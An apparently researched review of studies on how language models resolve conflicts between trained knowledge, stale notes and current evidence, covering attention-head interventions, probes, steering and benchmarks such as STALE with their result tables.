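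A probe tests whether the activations contain some piece of information, such as whether the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. It is a simple classifier, usually of the form

$$P(\text{conflict} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are numbers fitted on labelled examples, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. A probe can succeed even if the model makes no use of the information. Steering tests for use. Researchers add a fixed list of numbers $s$ to the activations, so that $h$ becomes $h + s$, and see whether the answers shift as intended.

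### Heads that copy and heads that recall

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models a false sentence such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. They made nearly 63,000 prompts by pairing countries with other countries' capitals. In Pythia-1.4b, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters and 384 attention heads, they found one head that consistently favoured the memorised capital and another that favoured the city in the prompt. When they multiplied the first head's output by −0.7, the model gave the prompt's city 88% of the time and the memorised capital 4%.

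A negative factor makes the head push against the memorised capital, so the 88% doesn't show what removing the head would do. The reverse intervention, strengthening the heads that support the true answer, worked less well. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) points out that when Yu and colleagues tried it, this model never gave the true answer more than 20% of the time. The method also transferred poorly to other kinds of fact, perhaps because the memory head specifically promotes geographic words.

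Yu and colleagues counted how often each name appears in Pythia's training text, which is public. The model kept the memorised capital more often for countries that appear often in that text. It was also less likely to switch to a false capital with a common name, so it switched to Beijing less often than to Palikir, the capital of Micronesia.

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, studied a smaller model, GPT-2 small, with 10,000 prompts of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 favoured the false answer in 96% of them, though the word "Redefine" invites that answer. Without the false statement, it had completed every sentence correctly. The attention heads contributed more to Google's lead over Apple than the feed-forward blocks did. The heads that favoured Apple did so indirectly, by attending to the word "Google"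 and lowering its score. Ortu and colleagues report that they strengthened the true answer substantially by multiplying a few of the values that set how strongly a head attends to a given word, rather than by switching heads off.

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* suggests that one of the GPT-2 attention heads may suppress copying in general, lowering the score of whatever word it reads, even when the word comes from a true statement. If so, strengthening that head would make an assistant less likely to repeat both stale notes and correct ones.

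The division of roles between heads also weakens in larger models. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main GPT-2 findings but found that the heads were much less specialised in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

### When a head changes sides

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) introduced PH3, a control method based on the two kinds of head. PH3 scores each head's influence on questions about capitals, then switches off the "memory heads" to favour the context or the "context heads" to favour trained knowledge. The paper tested this on eight models and also used the heads found with capitals for questions about languages, countries and continents.

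Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, retested PH3 on six kinds of fact and compared it with their own method, JuICE. The table gives the percentage of Llama2-7B's answers that were true when the aim was to make the model ignore false text.

| Intervention | No false text | One false sentence | Coherent false passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5 | 25.9 | 0.2 |
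| Prompt to answer from memory | 82.5 | 55.0 | 19.8 |
| Heads switched off (PH3) | 80.6 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| JuICE | 82.2 | 82.5 | 83.0 |

Switching off heads worked well against a single false sentence in this model. In the smaller Gemma-2b, it raised true answers only from 11.3% to 41.1%, and it lowered accuracy from 78.1% to 61.2% when there was no conflict. Instructions can probably do more than the prompt row shows, because these were base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions.

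Li and colleagues explain the weaker results by showing that a head's role depends on the text it receives. They took the four Gemma heads whose removal most increased the probability of the context's answer when the prompt contained one false sentence. When the prompt contained a coherent false passage, removing two of those four lowered that probability instead. Removing one of these two raised the probability by 0.13 with the single sentence and lowered it by 0.17 with the passage. The same head can therefore support either source, which corrects the picture of two separate kinds of head.

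Interventions can also cancel each other out. When the model was given a coherent false passage, the true answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the attention head whose removal helped most raised it to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it to only 0.14. Heads in later layers use the outputs of earlier heads, so removing an early head can change what a later one does. JuICE avoids this by running the model twice. It records the chosen heads' outputs in a first run without interventions, then adds scaled copies of them during the second.

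A small mathematical model in the same paper shows how one head can do both jobs. The head reads the copied word with strength $C_1$ and the subject of the question with strength $C_2$. It then raises the score of the copied word by an amount that depends on $C_3$, and that of the trained answer by one that depends on $C_4$. The model gives the trained answer when

$$e^{C_2} C_4 > e^{C_1} C_3$$

and copies otherwise. With the invented values $C_1 = 1$, $C_2 = 2$, $C_3 = 2$ and $C_4 = 1$, the left side is 7.4 and the right side 5.4, so the trained answer wins. If $C_1$ rises to 1.5, the right side becomes 9.0 and the model copies. Nothing in this comparison estimates which source is more reliable, except to the extent that training has set the strengths to reflect it.

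### False capitals and removed functions

Most of these studies measure a single word. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) compared short answers with code, using Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. For the short answers, they contradicted what the model had said about capitals and Olympic gold medallists. For the code, they had the model solve a Python problem, then asked again with a notice that Python had removed a function or operator used in its solution. In a third version, the notice also named an identical replacement. The table shows how often the models followed the false statement or the notice.

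| What the prompt contradicted | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capital | 47.7% | 7.6% | 0.5% |
| An Olympic winner | 100% | 95.2% | 76.7% |
| A function, now removed | 5.1% | 15.6% | 17.4% |
| A function, now replaced | 1.9% | 9.4% | 25.7% |
| An operator, now removed | 5.3% | 8.1% | 10.6% |

Larger models relied more on their weights when answering questions and less when writing code. The paper's conclusion mentions only the first trend. The second is plausibly due to skill, since a model that obeys a notice has to find another way to write the program. After a removal notice, 14.1% of the largest model's replies avoided the function and still worked, compared with 1.3% of the smallest model's.

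All three models mostly kept using functions that the prompt said no longer existed. The study counted such a program as correct if it passed the original tests, even though it would crash in the version of Python that the prompt described. But the notices were invented, and some were hard to believe, since a programming language is unlikely to drop a basic operator. Models might be more likely to follow a notice about a real library change, documented with a date and a version number.

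Naming a replacement made the 8B model more likely to comply, but 13.8% of its programs then used both the old function and the new one. The share of replies that complied and worked stayed at 14.1%.

Bae and colleagues attribute the gap between capitals and Olympic winners to the models' confidence, since capitals appear far more often in training data. They did not measure confidence for each question, so they are inferring this from two sets of facts that also differ in other ways. Their explanation agrees with ClashEval, which used the model's own probabilities to measure confidence.

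In another test, statements that announced a change, such as a city having "just become" the capital, made the 1B model much less likely to accept the false capital (4.3% instead of 47.7%) and the 8B model slightly more likely (2.4% instead of 0.5%). Since a foreign city rarely becomes a country's capital, the test is weak evidence of how models treat believable news.

### Detecting a conflict is easier than steering it

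Bae and colleagues describe the probes in the same study as detecting which source an answer relied on, but the probes may have learned to tell conflicting prompts from true ones instead. In the 8B model, probe accuracy on the questions rose from 66% at the first layer to 99% at the last, and on code it reached 100% by the middle layers. But the question data held 2,269 conflicting statements and 1,108 true ones, so always guessing "conflict" would be right 67% of the time, which is almost exactly the first-layer score.

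A harder test is whether a probe trained on questions works on code. In most layers, its accuracy was about 50%, no better than chance. The 80.65% accuracy in the paper's abstract comes from the best of the 8B model's 32 layers, although the layers on either side also beat chance. In one layer of the 3B model, accuracy fell to 28%, so the probe was systematically wrong there. If models of this size have a general signal that a text contradicts what they learned in training, it is weak.

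To steer the model, Bae and colleagues took the average difference in activations between conflicting and ordinary prompts, kept the part along the probe's direction, and added or subtracted it. In the 8B model, this switched the source the model used in 2% of cases for capitals, 12% for Olympic winners, and 14% and 8% for the two sets of programming problems. Steering code with a direction learned from questions succeeded in 12.6% of cases, though the abstract calls this figure an improvement over a random baseline, while the results list it as the success rate. So although the probe detected conflicts about capitals almost perfectly, it gave very little control over the answers.

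*Parameters vs. Context* (2026) looks for conflict in the model's output instead. Its method, CK-PLUG, measures how the context changes entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many words and low when it puts most of it on one. In the lecture case, entropy would rise if the model gave Room C a high probability before reading "Room A" and then split its probability between the two rooms. The method then adjusts how much the model relies on the context and on its own knowledge. The signal could mislead for this afternoon's one-off meeting, because the model starts with its probability spread over many rooms and even a stale note would lower the entropy.

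### What the training text teaches

If the strengths inside a model come from training, changing the training text should change which source the model follows. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, tested this with short biographies of 50,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university and subject of study. They trained a small eight-layer model from scratch on different versions of the text. Then they tested whether it could recall facts about people in its training text and use a passage about people who weren't, and which source it followed when a passage contradicted its training.

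The model learned to recall facts but not to use a passage when each training document stated a fact only once. When documents stated each fact twice in different words, it learned both, because it could predict the second mention from the first. It learned to use the passage before it learned to recall facts. When the passage conflicted with a recalled fact, this model always followed the passage, even for people whose facts it had learned very well.

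In the next version, Kim and colleagues changed 1% of the values in the first paragraph of each document and left the later paragraph correct. As training went on, the model switched from following the passage to relying on the knowledge stored in its weights. They attribute this to the errors, which limit how accurate copying can be. If a passage is right 99% of the time, recall becomes the better guide once its accuracy exceeds 99%. The model learned to make this comparison of reliabilities, which Bayes' rule calls for, just from predicting the next word.

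But the model also became bad at using passages about unfamiliar people, and its accuracy on them ended at 31.5%. Kim and colleagues largely fixed this by making some people much more common in the text than others. They used a Zipf distribution, in which the hundredth most common person appears a hundredth as often as the first, and accuracy on unfamiliar people rose to 84.0%. The model still needed the passages for rare people, so it relied on them there and on its weights for common people. With 10% errors, the same change raised accuracy only from 14.1% to 57.4%.

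Saved versions of Pythia from different points in training showed a similar pattern. Models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters first favoured the context, then relied increasingly on knowledge stored in their weights, with the largest model shifting the most. Nobody varied Pythia's training text, so this is a correlation.

Instruction tuning then reversed the preference. When the prompt contradicted what the model had learned in training, Pythia-6.9B gave the learned answer 87% of the time before instruction tuning and 18% after. Olmo-7B, another open model, went from 55% to 21%. This probably explains much of the difference between the base models in these studies, which tended to keep their learned answers, and the chat assistants, which accepted almost any lone sentence. Findings about base models, such as larger models relying more on what they learned in training, may therefore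 not hold for the assistants people use.

In a last experiment, Kim and colleagues briefly trained models further on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Models trained on clean text relied less on their weights, and models trained on text with errors relied on them more, especially where they were confident. The researchers suggest that developers add errors to the training text when a product will search the open web and remove them when it will use a curated database. An assistant with notes has reliable and unreliable sources in the same context, so a general distrust of supplied text would apply to a live calendar as well as an old note. The biographies also never changed, so the models had no reason to learn that a fact they know well may be out of date.

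The amount of text a model processes at once during training may matter too. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) argues that informative context during training leads a model to learn less into its weights and rely more on context, which would matter for models built to read long histories.

### From one-word answers to agents

These studies mostly examined the internals of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but some of the behaviour carries over to larger ones. When Jeripity Venkata told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to use its own knowledge, the model still followed the false sentence on 11.8% of obscure facts but on none of the most popular ones, which fits the frequency effect in Pythia. Outside researchers can't check whether similar attention heads produce this pattern in a proprietary model because they have no access to its activations.

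These methods suit short answers. Comparing the scores of "Warsaw" and "London" works because the conflict is over one word. An agent that reads "Room A" in its notes may decide whether to open the calendar, compare two dates and then write an email, and no single pair of words captures that choice. Steering gave only modest results even on code, which is still much simpler than an agent's task. Li and colleagues found that PH3's heads transferred from capitals to official languages but not to company headquarters, so a developer couldn't assume that heads found with capitals would work for room bookings.

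A stale note beside a live calendar entry is a conflict within the context, so making a model rely more on its context does not determine which one it will follow. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) studies a closer case, prompts whose worked examples contradict each other, in Qwen3 and Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters. It distinguishes attention heads that encode the conflict from "susceptible" heads involved in resolving it. Removing five to ten of what it calls vulnerability heads reduced the variance linked to position by 12% to 22.5%. The paper also warns against the common shortcut of replacing a head's activations with those from a prompt without the conflict. This removes the conflict itself, so a head can seem to resolve a disagreement that is no longer there.

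Tool results can also be wrong. MemToC, a benchmark listed in Hugging Face's *Daily Papers* in September 2026, compares tool results with models' own answers in 6,504 test cases and records which is correct. According to its description, earlier evaluations measured which source a model prefers without establishing which one is right. The same problem affects the steering results of Bae and colleagues, who counted a change of source as a success whether or not the new answer was right.

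## A stale note beside current evidence: which cues make models follow it

Before testing any model, Hu and Ramachandran built 300 short scenarios about everyday tasks, such as booking a room, finding a departure gate or choosing an airline, and read every one to confirm that it had a single correct action. They then gave the scenarios to four Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each scenario came in four versions: no note, a correct note, a stale note, and both the stale and the correct value stored.

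The model had to pick one of three actions. Hu and Ramachandran ran each scenario with the options in every rotated order, so a bias toward the first option couldn't affect the average. A program then checked the chosen action against the answer key, which avoids the problem of a grading model departing from the key.

In half of the scenarios, only the note contains the answer, as when a user asks for "my usual airline". In the other half, an authoritative tool such as a calendar also gives the current value, so a model that follows a stale note does so even though current evidence is available.

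### When the note is the only source

Without current evidence, the models nearly always followed the stale note, from 92% of cases for the smallest to 100% for the two largest. Hu and Ramachandran call this universal over-trust, but that description is hard to defend for this half of the test, because the note was the only evidence in the prompt about the user's airline. A model that distrusted the note could only guess, since the format didn't let it decline to answer or ask the user.

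Following the note is also the better policy if most notes are correct. For the 8B model, following every note gains more from correct notes than it loses from stale ones as long as fewer than 63% of them are stale. The models reached 94% to 100% accuracy with correct notes by following them.

Hu and Ramachandran also tested whether reasoning helps by turning on Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Reliance on the note rose from 92% to 99% in the 0.6B model and stayed at 100% in the 8B model. But they report this test only for scenarios without current evidence, where the correct value wasn't in the prompt and reasoning couldn't have found it. The test doesn't show whether thinking would help a model that has a calendar to compare with its note.

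When the notes held both the stale and the current value, the two smaller models chose the stale one half the time, and the two larger ones almost never did. Hu and Ramachandran interpret this pattern as reliance on stored values rather than random choice. But choosing at random between the two stored values would also give the smaller models' 50% rate. The larger models must have used some clue to which value was current, since without one even an ideal reader would choose correctly only half the time.

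They then tried two existing datasets, RGB and MisBench, with a wrong passage in place of a stale note. The models followed the passage 81% to 94% of the time. On RGB, the 8B model answered 41% of the questions correctly without a passage, and its accuracy fell 32 percentage points with a wrong one. The 0.6B model answered only 4% correctly without a passage, so its accuracy could fall by at most 4 points.

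### When the correct answer is also in the prompt

The scenarios with a tool test over-trust much better. Without a note, all four models chose the correct action at least 98% of the time, so any large drop in accuracy comes from the note. Hu and Ramachandran made the stale note more plausible in steps, for instance by making it look more recent. The table shows how often each model followed the note.

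| Model | Plain stale note | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 19% | 48% | 43% | 63% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0% | 43% | 45% | 72% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0% | 9% | 83% | 93% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 2% | 94% | 100% |

Three of the four models ignored a plain stale note, as most people would. At level 3, where the note looked newest, the 8B model never chose the current value. In one transcript, the authoritative source gave Gate B12, but the model sent the traveller to Gate A4. The smallest model did worst with the plain note but best at level 3, though it still followed the stale value in most cases at that level.

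Hu and Ramachandran also report the first level at which the stale note does statistically significant harm, which is the plain note for the 0.6B model and level 1 for the other three. This measure doesn't show how often each model followed the note. At level 1, the 1.7B model followed it 43% of the time and the 8B model only 2%.

STALE, an earlier benchmark, showed that models act on outdated notes. A ladder of plausibility shows that the size of the problem depends heavily on how the note looks, but it can't show which feature of the note is responsible.

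### Separating the cues

Hu and Ramachandran independently varied four features of the stale note: whether it had a label marking it as notes, whether its date was older or newer than the current entry's, whether its source sounded ordinary or official, and whether it came first or last. They ran every scenario in all 16 combinations.

The main effect of a feature is the average reliance across the eight combinations that have it, minus the average across the eight that don't:

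$$\text{effect of a newer date} = \bar{r}_{\text{newer}} - \bar{r}_{\text{older}}$$

If a model followed the note 70% of the time on average when the date was newer and 14% when the date was older, the effect would be 0.56. Each group of eight contains every combination of the other three features once, so those features balance out.

The researchers repeated the test with three Llama models from Meta. The table gives the main effects. An effect of +0.10 means the change made the model follow the stale note 10 percentage points more often.

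| Change to the stale note | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label removed | +0.23 | +0.39 | +0.30 | +0.32 | 0.00 | +0.14 | +0.33 |
| Date made newer | +0.26 | +0.15 | +0.52 | +0.56 | +0.06 | +0.53 | +0.41 |
| Source made official | +0.13 | +0.11 | +0.12 | +0.14 | −0.03 | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| Note placed first | +0.22 | −0.01 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.00 | −0.12 | −0.25 |

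#### Dates and labels

The date had the biggest effect in the larger models. Their reliance on the note jumped when its date was just one day later than the current entry's, then stayed level as the gap grew. These models read the dates correctly in a separate check, so misreading can't explain the jump. Restoring the label removed the jump.

The label still doesn't protect the model completely. For the 8B model, subtracting the label's effect from the date's (0.56 − 0.32) shows that, averaged over source and position, it followed labelled notes with a newer date about 24 points more often than unlabelled notes with an older one. It must then have followed at least 24% of the labelled notes with a newer date. The label probably removed the jump completely only for the source and position used in that check.

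The two effects add up to 0.88, the difference between how often the 8B model followed an unlabelled note with a newer date and how often it followed a labelled note with an older date. Developers can therefore strongly influence which value the model uses by choosing how notes appear in the prompt.

#### Source and position

An official-sounding source had a small effect at almost every model size. The effect was even smaller when the dates favoured neither entry, though in that case it grew with model size. In a related test, an official-sounding note contradicted something the user had said first-hand, and labelling the current information as current reduced the 8B model's reliance on the note to zero. Writing style also made little difference. Across six styles of false passage in MisBench, no model's reliance varied by more than 19 points, although every model relied least on casual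 blog posts.

Placing the stale note first made the smallest Qwen3 model more likely to follow it and the 4B and 8B models less likely. The larger models tended to follow whatever came last, which makes sense if they treat the prompt as a chronological record.

In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) found signs of the same habit in a test with 468 real facts that had changed, such as the team a cyclist rides for. A program retrieved stored statements about each fact, and a model answered from them. One method put the newest statement first. When the statements had no dates, Qwen2.5-14B's answers were 23 points less accurate with this method than with a list sorted by similarity to the question. When Murshed reversed the order so that the newest statement came last, the same method was 14 points more accurate than the similarity-sorted list.

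#### Larger and smaller models

Hu and Ramachandran tested the differences between model sizes directly instead of comparing each model's result with zero. The date's effect was 0.30 larger in the 8B model than in the 0.6B model, and the effect of placing the note first was 0.33 lower. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. The main effects also held when they resampled whole groups of similar scenarios, which matters because many of the 300 scenarios share a template.

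The date's effect doesn't rise steadily with model size. It is lower in Qwen3 1.7B than in Qwen3 0.6B, and lower in Llama 8B than in Llama 3B. The two smallest Qwen3 models and Llama 1B respond fairly weakly to the date, while the other four models respond strongly. This looks more like an ability that appears at around 3 or 4 billion parameters than a weakness that keeps growing with size. Llama 1B's result is weak evidence, though, because its accuracy without a note was close to guessing.

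*Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite trend with search results. The researchers added invented publication dates to passages and asked seven models to rank them by relevance. Every model moved passages with newer dates up the list, but larger models moved them less. On one collection, a passage's rank changed by an average of 3.5 places with Qwen2.5-7B and 1.9 with Qwen2.5-72B. Llama 3 showed the same pattern at 8B and 70B.

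The studies can both be right. The largest models in the Qwen3 test are about the size of the smallest ones that Fang and colleagues used, so the effect might grow with model size up to a few billion parameters and then shrink. The tasks also differ. A publication date often has no bearing on whether a passage answers a question, so a better model should learn to disregard it, but the date of a note about a room matters. Earlier comparisons of model size are just as mixed. ConflictBank found that larger models can be more susceptible to conflicting evidence, while a study of sycophancy found them better at resisting users who wrongly tell them they are mistaken.

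### Is following the newer note a mistake?

Someone who finds a calendar entry written on Monday for Room B and a note written on Tuesday for Room A might well go to Room A, because the later record may reflect a room change. Hu and Ramachandran chose the note's date and knew it was misleading, but the model had no direct way to detect this.

The length of the gap gives one reason to think the models went wrong. Suppose again that room assignments change every 200 days on average, that notes are right 95% of the time, and that Rooms A and B are the only candidates. Suppose also that the calendar entry was correct on its own date. If the note's date is $t$ days later, the odds that the meeting is now in Room A are

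$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{1 - e^{-t/200}}{e^{-t/200}} \times \frac{0.95}{0.05}$$

With a gap of one day, there is only a 0.5% chance that the room changed, and the probability of Room A is about 9% even after counting the note as evidence. With a gap of 30 days, the probability of Room A is about 75%. The note becomes the better choice after roughly ten days, but the models switched after one day, when a mistaken note was still far more likely than a real move.

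These figures are invented. People often write a note because something has just changed, which would make an earlier switch reasonable. If a real move had occurred in a quarter of all one-day gaps, following the note would be right. The prompts did not include such a rate, so a strong preference for the newer note rests on an assumption about how people keep records.

A deeper problem is that a note's date may not show when its content was true. *LEDGER* (2026), a proposal for agent memory, separates valid time, when a value was true, from recording time, when it entered the memory. If an assistant summarises an old email on Tuesday, the note gets Tuesday's date even if the room in the email was already out of date. The note then has a later recording time than the calendar entry, but its value stopped being valid earlier.

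The age of an entry hardly matters in a live calendar. Someone may have booked Room B months ago, but reading the calendar now confirms that the booking still stands. A model that identifies the calendar as live should keep Room B whatever the note's date. This is the strongest argument that the 8B model's answers were wrong. The label may have helped because marking one item as notes makes it easier to recognise the other as the live source.

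The test is less clear-cut than this because the current entry also had a date, which makes it natural to compare the two as records of the same kind. Without the label, and with a newer date on the stale note, the model had few clues that the calendar should take priority. When it failed every time at level 3, it was probably applying a sensible rule to a misleading date.

Preferring the newest note can fail even when the dates are accurate. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three cases: a new state that replaces an old one, a correction of something that was never true, and values that both hold in different contexts. If a team uses Room A for its own meetings and Room B for clients, neither note is stale, and a model that keeps only the newer one loses a fact it needs. The survey warns against handling all three cases by letting the newest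 value win.

Misleading dates can also arise outside experiments. A memory system that rewrites its notes could stamp an old fact with the date of the rewrite, and imported records may carry the date of the import. Murshed measured how such errors affect retrieval. With correct dates, sorting the two most similar statements by date put the current value first for 93% of questions. With shuffled dates, this fell to 48%, almost the same as ignoring dates (46%). A system that replaced each old value with whatever arrived last was unaffected by shuffled dates, but its score fell from 97% to 47% when the statements arrived out of order.

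### What helped

Hu and Ramachandran compared three ways of presenting the same conflict. They gave the models both entries unmarked, added a source and date to each, or removed the stale entry. The table shows how often the models chose the correct action.

| Model | Both entries, unmarked | Source and date added | Stale entry removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 49% | 79% | 95% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 43% | 72% | 100% |
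| Qwen3 4B | 37% | 90% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | 41% | 95% | 100% |

They conclude that sources and dates are enough for the two larger models, while the smaller ones recover only when someone resolves the conflict for them. The smaller models gained almost 30 points from the added information, so it was worth including for them too, but they still chose wrongly in more than a fifth of cases.

The models scored perfectly in the last column, where the stale entry had been removed, but they then had only one value to act on, and whoever removed the entry had to know already that it was stale. The scores do show that the models could carry out these tasks, so their errors with both entries present came from the conflict between the entries.

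Dates improved the 8B model's accuracy here, but a newer date on the stale note did the most damage in the 16 combinations. Both results follow if the larger models are good at using dates, because that ability helps or hurts depending on the quality of the dates.

Murshed found a similar benefit from dates in his test of changing facts. When older versions of a fact followed the current statement, Qwen2.5-14B answered 33% of questions correctly and GLM-4.6, another open model, answered 68%. Both answered 98% correctly when the older versions were removed. Keeping all the older versions but showing the correct year beside each statement raised accuracy to 98% for Qwen and 96% for GLM, so a developer with reliable dates may not need to delete old versions.

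Hu and Ramachandran also left the stale note in place and marked the current entry as authoritative. The idea draws on Reddy and Challaram's *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (2026), which describes a program that picks the newest version when each one carries an explicit version marker. When the stale note was dated one day later than the current entry, the mark lowered reliance on it by 42 points in the 4B model and 33 in the 8B model, but had almost no effect on the two smaller models.

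An instruction to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect and sometimes made models rely more on the stale note. The wording may explain this, because in that test the stale note was the newest item and the calendar was the authoritative one, so the instruction could support choosing either.

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) show in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* that an outdated statement can mislead models even when the prompt says which statement is newer. They gave two models 74 questions, each with four numbered statements, and explained that higher-numbered statements replaced lower-numbered ones. Both models got every question right when one statement held the latest answer and the other three were irrelevant. When the researchers swapped one irrelevant statement for the outdated version of the answer, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B.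 In all 50 errors, the model gave the outdated answer.

The amount of text was about the same, so it can't explain the drop. But trained knowledge may explain part of it, because the updates were mostly false in the real world. In one case, the old statement gave Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and the update gave Thomas Kyd. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that a model that answers Beaumarchais could be following the old statement, its weights or both. The weights would not support a note about Room A in this way.

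In a separate test on 100 questions from the same collection, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45% to 32% as the retrieved text grew from 64 to 512 tokens, even though the text always included the latest statement. An assistant that fetches extra notes to be safe could therefore become less accurate, even if the right note is among them.

### Notes, documents and live tools

Presenting a wrong item as a memory gave it no special weight in tests by Hu and Ramachandran, who also presented the same item as a document and as an earlier message. The 0.6B model followed it 31% of the time when it was presented as a memory, 62% as a document and 22% as a message. The 1.7B and 4B models also followed documents slightly more often than memories.

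The larger models hardly ever followed the wrong item in this comparison. The 8B model followed it in 3% of cases when it was a memory and 2% when it was a document, a difference that could be chance. Repeating the comparison with an item dated later than the calendar entry would be more useful, because these models do fail in that case.

All of these results come from fixed text. The calendar's answer was already in the prompt, so the model never had to decide whether to look it up, and it couldn't look again when the entries disagreed. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, reports that when retrieval returned old and new values together without dates or sources, the agents averaged them, asked for clarification or picked the stale one. Asking would often be the best response to two records that can't be reconciled, but a test with three fixed actions can't record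 it.

The size comparisons are also limited because each Qwen3 model was trained separately, so a difference between the 0.6B and 8B models may come from training as well as the number of parameters. The two smaller Llama models are from release 3.2, while the largest is from 3.1. Hu and Ramachandran stopped at 8 billion parameters partly because of limited hardware memory. Commercial assistants run on far larger models, which might treat a suspicious date differently.

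## Long conversations: noticing that later events have overtaken a note

In the tests with rooms and gates, the stale note and the current entry gave different values for the same thing, so a model could find the conflict by comparing two lines. In conversations, the conflict is often less clear. Suppose a user tells an assistant that they enjoy cycling to work every day. Months later, they mention that they broke a leg and ask how to recover. When they next ask for help planning a commute, the assistant shouldn't suggest the bike, even though the user never said they had stopped cycling.

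Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) use this example in *STALE* to introduce what they call an implicit conflict, in which a later remark makes an earlier belief about the user untenable but nobody in the conversation says so. Their definition excludes remarks containing phrases like "I no longer" or "actually, I now", because a model could spot those from the wording alone.

### The same attribute or a linked one

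In the simpler type of conflict, both remarks concern the same attribute. For example, a user says they live in Seattle and later talks about setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other type, a change in one attribute means another no longer holds. The broken leg changes the user's health, which rules out cycling for now. To spot this second type, a model has to apply general knowledge from its training to what the user said.

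Some of these links are weak. In another of the paper's examples, a user who had got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in their boot, driven indoors by dry heat. This is meant to show that the user has left Portland, but they could be on holiday. The cycling note may also become accurate again when the leg heals, so an assistant that deleted it would lose something useful.

### Building and judging the scenarios

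Chao and colleagues started from a list of 104 attributes, such as commuting, diet and debt. One language model wrote an old statement about an attribute. GPT-5.2 then wrote a later statement that undermined it, and checked that the pair was plausible, incompatible and free of explicit corrections. Models playing the user and the assistant turned each statement into a short chat. The researchers placed the two chats in a history of 50 chats, about 152,000 tokens long, and filled the rest with unrelated chats from an older benchmark. At least one member of the team reviewed every scenario. The final set has 200 scenarios of each type.

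Each scenario comes with three questions, or probes, for a total of 1,200:

- The direct question (state resolution) asks whether the old fact still holds, for example whether the user still commutes by bike.
- The false-premise question (premise resistance) takes the old fact for granted, for example by asking for a new scenic cycling route because the user enjoys the daily ride.
- The everyday task (implicit policy adaptation) mentions neither fact. The user has a meeting at the office tomorrow and asks for the best way to get there.

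Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged the answers. It received both statements and an explanation of the conflict, and marked each answer pass or fail. Vague answers to the everyday task failed even if they were harmless, so a failure doesn't always mean the tested model relied on the old fact.

### Results by model and probe

The table shows the percentage of answers that passed. In the last two rows, GPT-4o-mini answered with the help of a memory system. In the other rows, the models read the chat history directly, although the researchers removed some unrelated chats for GPT-4o-mini and Llama, whose context limits were too small for the full history.

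| Model | Direct: same attribute | Direct: linked attribute | False premise: same | False premise: linked | Task: same | Task: linked | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 | 69.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39.0 | 23.0 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.0 | 25.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 42.0 | 23.5 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
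| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.0 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 7.5 | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 20.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 6.5 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.5 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| LightMem | 52.5 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMem | 91.0 | 89.0 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 32.0 | 43.0 | 68.0 |

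Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall score of 55.2% combines results ranging from 14% to 92%. It nearly always recognised that an old fact no longer held when asked directly about a change in the same attribute, but it objected less than a third of the time when the question falsely assumed the old fact still held. None of the other models without a memory system passed more than 5% of these false-premise questions.

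A question can also be evidence of the user's current state. If someone asks for a cycling route, their leg may have healed. Chao and colleagues tried to rule this out by using a model to choose question dates when the injury should still matter. A careful assistant would mention the injury either way. A response only had to acknowledge it to pass, so the near-zero scores mean that most models didn't mention it at all.

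Changes in a linked attribute were harder for nearly every model, mainly on the direct questions and the tasks. GPT-5.4's score on the direct questions fell from 35% to 9%.

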